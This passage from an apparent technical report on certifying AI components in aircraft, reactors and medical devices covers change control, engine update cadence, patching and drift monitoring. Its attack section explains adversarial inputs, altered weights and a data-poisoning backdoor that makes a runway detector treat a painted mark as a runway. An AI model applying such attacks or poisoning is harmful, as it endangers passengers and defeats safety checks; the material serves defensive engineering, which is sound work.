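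The lack of a specification is a more serious obstacle. An autopilot that holds altitude has a definite job in a known environment. A general agent might be asked to sort out someone's invoices and then to plan their mother's funeral, and nobody can list the hazards of every task in advance. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, and suggest that developers work through representative applications in detail. That would reveal much about those applications but not cover the others. Their methods therefore fit an agent with a narrow job and a few tools much better than one with access to someone's whole computer.

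Certification is most advanced for components that predate language-model agents. QNX OS for Safety, which has a SIL 3 certificate, could prevent an agent's programs from accessing a controller's memory. AgentSpec, the Sovereign Agentic Loops prototype, and Rosenthal's gate are research software tested by their own developers. Little is public about the safety of commercial agents. A survey of 30 deployed agents, cited by He and Yu, found no disclosed internal safety results for 25 of them.

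A certificate for a general-purpose harness would also leave many safety questions open, because safety depends on the specific use, as it does for aircraft software. An assessor could examine the reactor gate for one reactor with a known trip and known recipes. The same code used with a different reactor would need a new hazard analysis, because 80 °C might not be safe there.

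## Updates and attacks after approval

An assessor or regulator approves one particular version of the software, so changing it raises the same difficulty as changing the reactor. Developers will still want to retrain the model, fix faults and close security holes, and each time they have to work out how much of the original evidence still applies.

### Changing an approved baseline

Engineers call the approved version the *baseline*. For the runway detector, it includes the weights, the model description, the inference engine, the driver, the operating system's settings, the chip, and the compiler that built the code. Each item has its own version label. For software that an airline can load in service, the FAA also expects that someone can check the part number once the software is in the aircraft.

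NVIDIA (2026) lists the known faults in a vehicle version of TensorRT, its inference engine, including a tool used when preparing networks that reports the wrong TensorRT version. An engineer who copied that number into the project's records would be recording the wrong version.

A change usually starts with a request for something new or a *problem report*, which describes a fault. The developer then carries out a *change impact analysis* to determine what will change, what else that affects and what needs verifying again. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) lists what to consider: the software level, processes, tools, processor, configuration data, interfaces, requirements, design and code.

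The next step is to run *regression tests*, which repeat earlier tests to find out whether the change has broken something that used to work. Finally, the change needs approval. Under US law, a change to an aircraft's design is minor if it has no appreciable effect on reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that matters for airworthiness. Every other change is major, and the company must submit its evidence to the FAA. A company can approve minor changes by a method agreed with the FAA beforehand.

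### Three changes to the runway detector

In the design with radio guidance as the network's backup, the network has DAL C. The comparator and radio guidance have DAL A and run in their own partitions.

If the developer retrains the network on more snowy images and changes only the weights, the inference engine's code reviews and structural coverage remain valid, but engineers have to repeat all the accuracy tests. They also have to repeat the comparison between the trained and deployed models, because larger weights could cause new integer overflows.

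A better average can also hide new mistakes. Suppose the old network missed 200 of 10,000 test runways and the new one misses 150. If the old network found 60 of those 150, and most of those 60 are at one airport, landings there have become more dangerous. Engineers should look at these 60 individually.

If the developer installs a new version of the engine but keeps the same weights, the training records remain valid, and so do the accuracy results if the outputs stay within the agreed numerical margin. But the developer has to update the code evidence wherever the code changed and establish the timing again. According to NVIDIA's *TensorRT Release Properties*, a network compiled for the standard version of TensorRT works only with the same version number, down to the build, so the developer also has to recompile the network for a new version.

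The new version may also behave differently by default. TensorRT 11 can split a network's work into several parallel streams, but the safety version of TensorRT 10 always used one. NVIDIA warns that safety applications written for version 10 may fail at run time if they load such a network without first registering the extra streams. Developers can avoid this by setting the number of extra streams to zero. The release notes also describe object detectors in which tiny numerical differences change which of several detections with similar scores the software selects, although the most confident detections remain accurate.

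The last change is a new accelerator driver, with the same weights and engine. The driver affects memory traffic and can affect which arithmetic routines run, even though this looks like the smallest of the three changes. In the earlier timing example, the network finished in 32.5 ms against a limit of 33.3 ms. If the new driver takes one millisecond longer to copy each image, the network misses every deadline. Engineers also have to check again that the driver can't make the accelerator access the comparator's memory.

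| Evidence | New weights | New engine version | New driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and levels | Survives if the task and operating limits stay the same | Survives | Survives |
| Training and data records | Redo | Survives | Survives |
| Reviews and coverage of the engine's code | Survives | Redo for changed and affected code | Survives if the interface is unchanged |
| Accuracy on test images | Redo | Survives if outputs stay within the margin | Survives if outputs stay within the margin |
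| Agreement with the trained model | Redo | Redo | Redo |
| Worst-case execution time | Survives if the code takes the same steps whatever the weights | Redo | Redo |
| Reviews and tests of the comparator's code | Survives | Survives | Survives if partitioning still holds |
| How often the comparator misses the network's errors | Redo | Survives if outputs stay within the margin | Survives if outputs stay within the margin |

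The last row is easy to overlook because nobody has edited the comparator. But a retrained network may make different mistakes, and the comparator may be worse at catching them.

### How fast inference engines change

ONNX Runtime's published plan is to release a new version every quarter, with patches when necessary, but the actual pace has been faster. NuGet's *Microsoft.ML.OnnxRuntime*, the engine's page in a directory of software packages, lists 14 stable releases in the twelve months to 22 September 2026, including five new feature versions released within 110 days. The true total is higher, because the list omits at least two patches, including the one in NewReleases' *ONNX Runtime v1.28.2*.

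An aircraft's software may stay the same for years, and approval alone can take that long. Avidyne applied for approval of its traffic detector in December 2021 and doesn't appear to have announced that it was approved. At the recent pace, a software engine frozen when Avidyne applied would now be nearly 70 releases behind.

Being out of date isn't dangerous in itself, and most new features are irrelevant to a fixed network, but security fixes arrive together with other changes. NewReleases' *ONNX Runtime v1.29.0*, a copy of the August 2026 release notes, lists dozens of added safety checks, including missing checks on the inputs to pooling and LSTM layers. It also lists new arithmetic routines for Arm processors and corrections to the results of some pooling and 8-bit operations. A developer who installs the release for its security fixes may therefore also get different outputs from the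 network.

An update can also force changes elsewhere. NewReleases' *ONNX Runtime v1.25.0* describes an April 2026 version that no longer works with version 11 of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for computing on its graphics processors. Developers who build this version themselves also need a newer compiler. Users of CUDA 11 could stay on version 1.24, but NuGet lists no release of 1.24 after March. They can copy later security fixes into the old code, which avoids installing a new driver, but they must then maintain their own version of the engine.

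Suppliers to the car industry already maintain software branches that change more slowly. NVIDIA's July 2026 vehicle release was TensorRT 11.0.1, while its *Release Notes* for ordinary computers list versions up to 11.5.0. A slower branch gives customers fewer changes to analyse, but the supplier still has to fix its security holes.

### Approving a class of changes in advance

In the United States, the manufacturer of an AI medical device can include a *predetermined change control plan* in its application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and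 install them, and assess their effects.

For example, a plan for software that finds tumours in scans might allow retraining on images from new scanners. It would hold the network's structure constant and set the source of the test scans and the minimum share of tumours that each new version must find. The plan would not cover a different disease or a new group of patients. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also explains when a modification still needs a new application.

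Such a plan should limit the number of times a manufacturer can attempt a test, or require stronger evidence after each failure. Suppose a network that is slightly too poor to be safe has a 5% chance of passing. If the manufacturer trains 20 such networks and tests each on fresh scans, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The manufacturer should also have to compare every new version with the one that the FDA originally authorised. If each update may be half a percentage point worse than the last, ten updates can lower performance by five points without breaking the rule.

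Aviation has no direct equivalent. The closest is probably *user-modifiable software*, which an airline can change within set limits without regulatory review of each change. But the design has to protect the rest of the software from the airline's changes, and the FAA requires the modifiable part to be developed to at least its assigned level. This arrangement suits a checklist on a display much better than the weights of a runway detector. Neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have published a rule on whether new weights count as a minor change. A minor change must have no appreciable effect on airworthiness, which would be hard to claim for a retrained network that recognises different runways.

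UN Regulation 156 requires car manufacturers to have an approved system for managing software updates. The manufacturer assesses whether an update affects anything covered by the vehicle's type approval and, if so, goes back to the approval authority before installing it. The authority has approved the manufacturer's process but hasn't agreed in advance to a range of new behaviour. In the United States, manufacturers don't need advance permission for an update.

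### Why an attacker breaks the safety calculation

Safety engineers ask how often a dangerous combination of circumstances will occur, but an attacker looks for that combination and causes it. Suppose one camera image in a billion makes the detector report a false runway. At thirty random images a second, this would happen about once a year. Someone who finds one of these images and can put it in front of the camera can cause the failure on demand in every aircraft that uses the same network.

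Finding such a change can be easy with a copy of the weights. The small layer described earlier had weights 2 and −1, and turned the input (1, 3) into −1, which ReLU replaced with 0. An attacker who can change each input by 0.4 can tell from the signs of the weights to raise the first and lower the second. The input becomes (1.4, 2.6), and the output rises from 0 to 0.2. If the attacker chose at random whether to raise or lower each input by 0.4, only one of the four combinations would have this effect.

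The gap widens with more inputs. If a layer has 1,000 weights of equal size, random changes to the inputs mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by about √1,000, or 32, times the effect of changing one input. An attacker can make all the changes push in the same direction, which shifts the total by 1,000 times that effect. Sampling methods such as RoMA, which apply random changes to images, could therefore give a very low failure estimate for a network that an attacker can easily fool. Attackers don't always have the weights, but they may be able to buy the product and experiment with it.

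Ordinary protection against corrupted files has a similar weakness. The FAA requires protection against corrupt or partial loading of new software, and a checksum works well for this. A 32-bit checksum misses about one random corruption in four billion. But an attacker who changes the weights can calculate a new checksum. Preventing this requires a *digital signature*, which nobody can produce without a secret key.

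Attacks also make it harder to argue that the sensors fail independently, because an attacker can interfere with the radio signal while showing the camera a misleading pattern. Having to fool two kinds of sensor makes the attack harder, but multiplying their natural failure rates doesn't measure how hard the attack is.

### What the security standards add

Separate standards deal with deliberate attacks. In aviation, DO-326A (ED-202A in Europe) describes how to identify threats to an aircraft's systems, assess their effect on safety and show that the protection is adequate. It covers unauthorised electronic interaction, such as someone reaching the flight computers through the cabin network. ISO/SAE 21434 is a similar standard for cars. Engineers describe the possible damage, trace the steps an attacker would have to take, and rate how feasible each attack is from the time, expertise and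 equipment it requires. They also have to watch for new weaknesses after the cars are sold.

IEC 62443 covers industrial control systems. It divides a plant into zones and controls the connections between them, which would help prevent anyone from bypassing the gate in front of the reactor. It also has four *security levels*, which are based on the attacker's skill and resources and are separate from SILs. The reactor gate might need only SIL 1 for accidental failures but security level 3 if a capable group wants to damage the plant.

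Jones Day's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that EASA's Part-IS requires organisations to manage information security risks that could affect safety, detect and recover from incidents, report certain incidents and weaknesses to the authorities, and consider their suppliers. The rules have applied to design and production companies since October 2025, and to airlines and maintenance companies since February 2026. EASA expects the basic arrangements from the start but allows a further 18 months for full compliance. Fines can reach 4% of annual turnover.

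All of this would make it harder to break into an AI developer or a vehicle. But these standards deal mainly with conventional computers and networks, and they leave gaps around learned models:

| Threat | Example | Where general security controls help | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered weights | An intruder changes part of the weights file | Signatures and access controls | A change made before the developer signs the file, which reviewers can't find by reading the weights |
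| Poisoned data | Someone adds training images that teach the network to treat a certain painted mark as a runway | Control over who can edit the data | Ordinary accuracy tests pass, because no test image contains the mark |
| Hostile inputs | Someone paints that mark, or another misleading pattern, on a taxiway | Very little, because nobody enters a computer | How much effort it takes to fool the network |
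| Compromised dependencies | A developer downloads a tampered model or library | Supplier checks and lists of known weaknesses | Whether a downloaded model contains hidden behaviour |

A flaw in the ONNX toolkit illustrates the last threat. NixOS, a version of Linux, tracks a weakness in ONNX versions up to 1.20.1 that lets a program download a model from an untrusted source without showing the usual warning. NVIDIA lists ONNX 1.20.0 as the version tested for its July 2026 vehicle release, so a developer who moves to a later version to avoid the flaw is no longer using the tested combination. The flaw affects the workstation where people prepare the model, so the vehicle's own defences wouldn't stop a bad model from arriving with a valid signature.

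The first issue of ED-324, still a draft, won't fill these gaps because it leaves out information security. EUROCAE lists a separate report on security concerns in developing AI for aviation, which is also a draft and has a target date of 31 December 2026. That report can help developers, but it isn't a method that regulators have agreed to accept.

### Patching quickly without starting again

When a supplier publishes a security fix, attackers can study it to find the vulnerability in products that haven't been updated. Installing the fix at once could introduce a new fault into a safety system, but taking six months to verify it first leaves a publicly known vulnerability open for that time. AIA (2022) wanted the updated aviation security standard to include change impact analysis that identifies the security effects of a change and fits the existing rules for classifying design changes.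 That would avoid two unconnected analyses of the same fix, though engineers would still have to verify it.

Sometimes they can show that a patch isn't needed. Many of the August fixes to ONNX Runtime concern operations that a particular network doesn't use, or model files with invalid sizes. If the aircraft runs C code generated for one network, most of the vulnerable code isn't there. If it accepts only one signed model and images of one size, an attacker may have no way to trigger the remaining flaws. They have to make this argument separately for each flaw, and it no longer holds if someone steals the signing key.

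Keeping the most trusted parts small also makes updates easier. A comparator of a few hundred lines needs fewer patches than an engine with thousands of routines, and partitioning lets engineers patch the engine without repeating all the comparator's tests. While engineers verify a fix, the airline can also switch the network off and use the radio guidance alone. This is an option only for vehicles that can operate safely without the AI.

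Developers can divide the evidence into modules too. If each component has an assume-guarantee contract with its neighbours, engineers need to recheck only the guarantees that a change affects. This can fail when a component depends on an assumption that nobody wrote down. For example, applications for TensorRT 10 could assume a single stream until version 11 changed the default.

Much of the repeated testing can be automated. NVIDIA plans a checker that runs each compiled routine on the target board with boundary cases, compares the results with an independent calculation on an ordinary processor, and identifies any layer that differs too much. After an engine or driver update, this would quickly reproduce an important part of the evidence. The checker doesn't test speed, so timing needs separate checks. Developers who use the checker to replace other verification may have to qualify it.

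After installation, developers can look for signs that the approval evidence no longer applies. *Drift monitoring* compares the system's inputs and outputs in service with those recorded during training and testing. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) recommends drift monitoring as part of assurance throughout a system's life, but finds that practical guidance for the operating phase is still vague or leaves the work to developers and operators.

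Such monitoring needs a lot of data. Suppose the comparator normally rejects the network's answer on one approach in 1,000, and the developer investigates if there are at least 20 rejections in 10,000 approaches. If the rejection rate hasn't changed, chance alone leads to an investigation in about one of every 300 sets of 10,000 approaches. If the rate has doubled, just over half of the sets lead to one. One aircraft making five landings a day would take more than five years to collect 10,000 approaches, while a fleet of 100 would take 20 days. The count also leaves out errors that the comparator misses, and a deliberate attack might happen only once, which would barely change the count.
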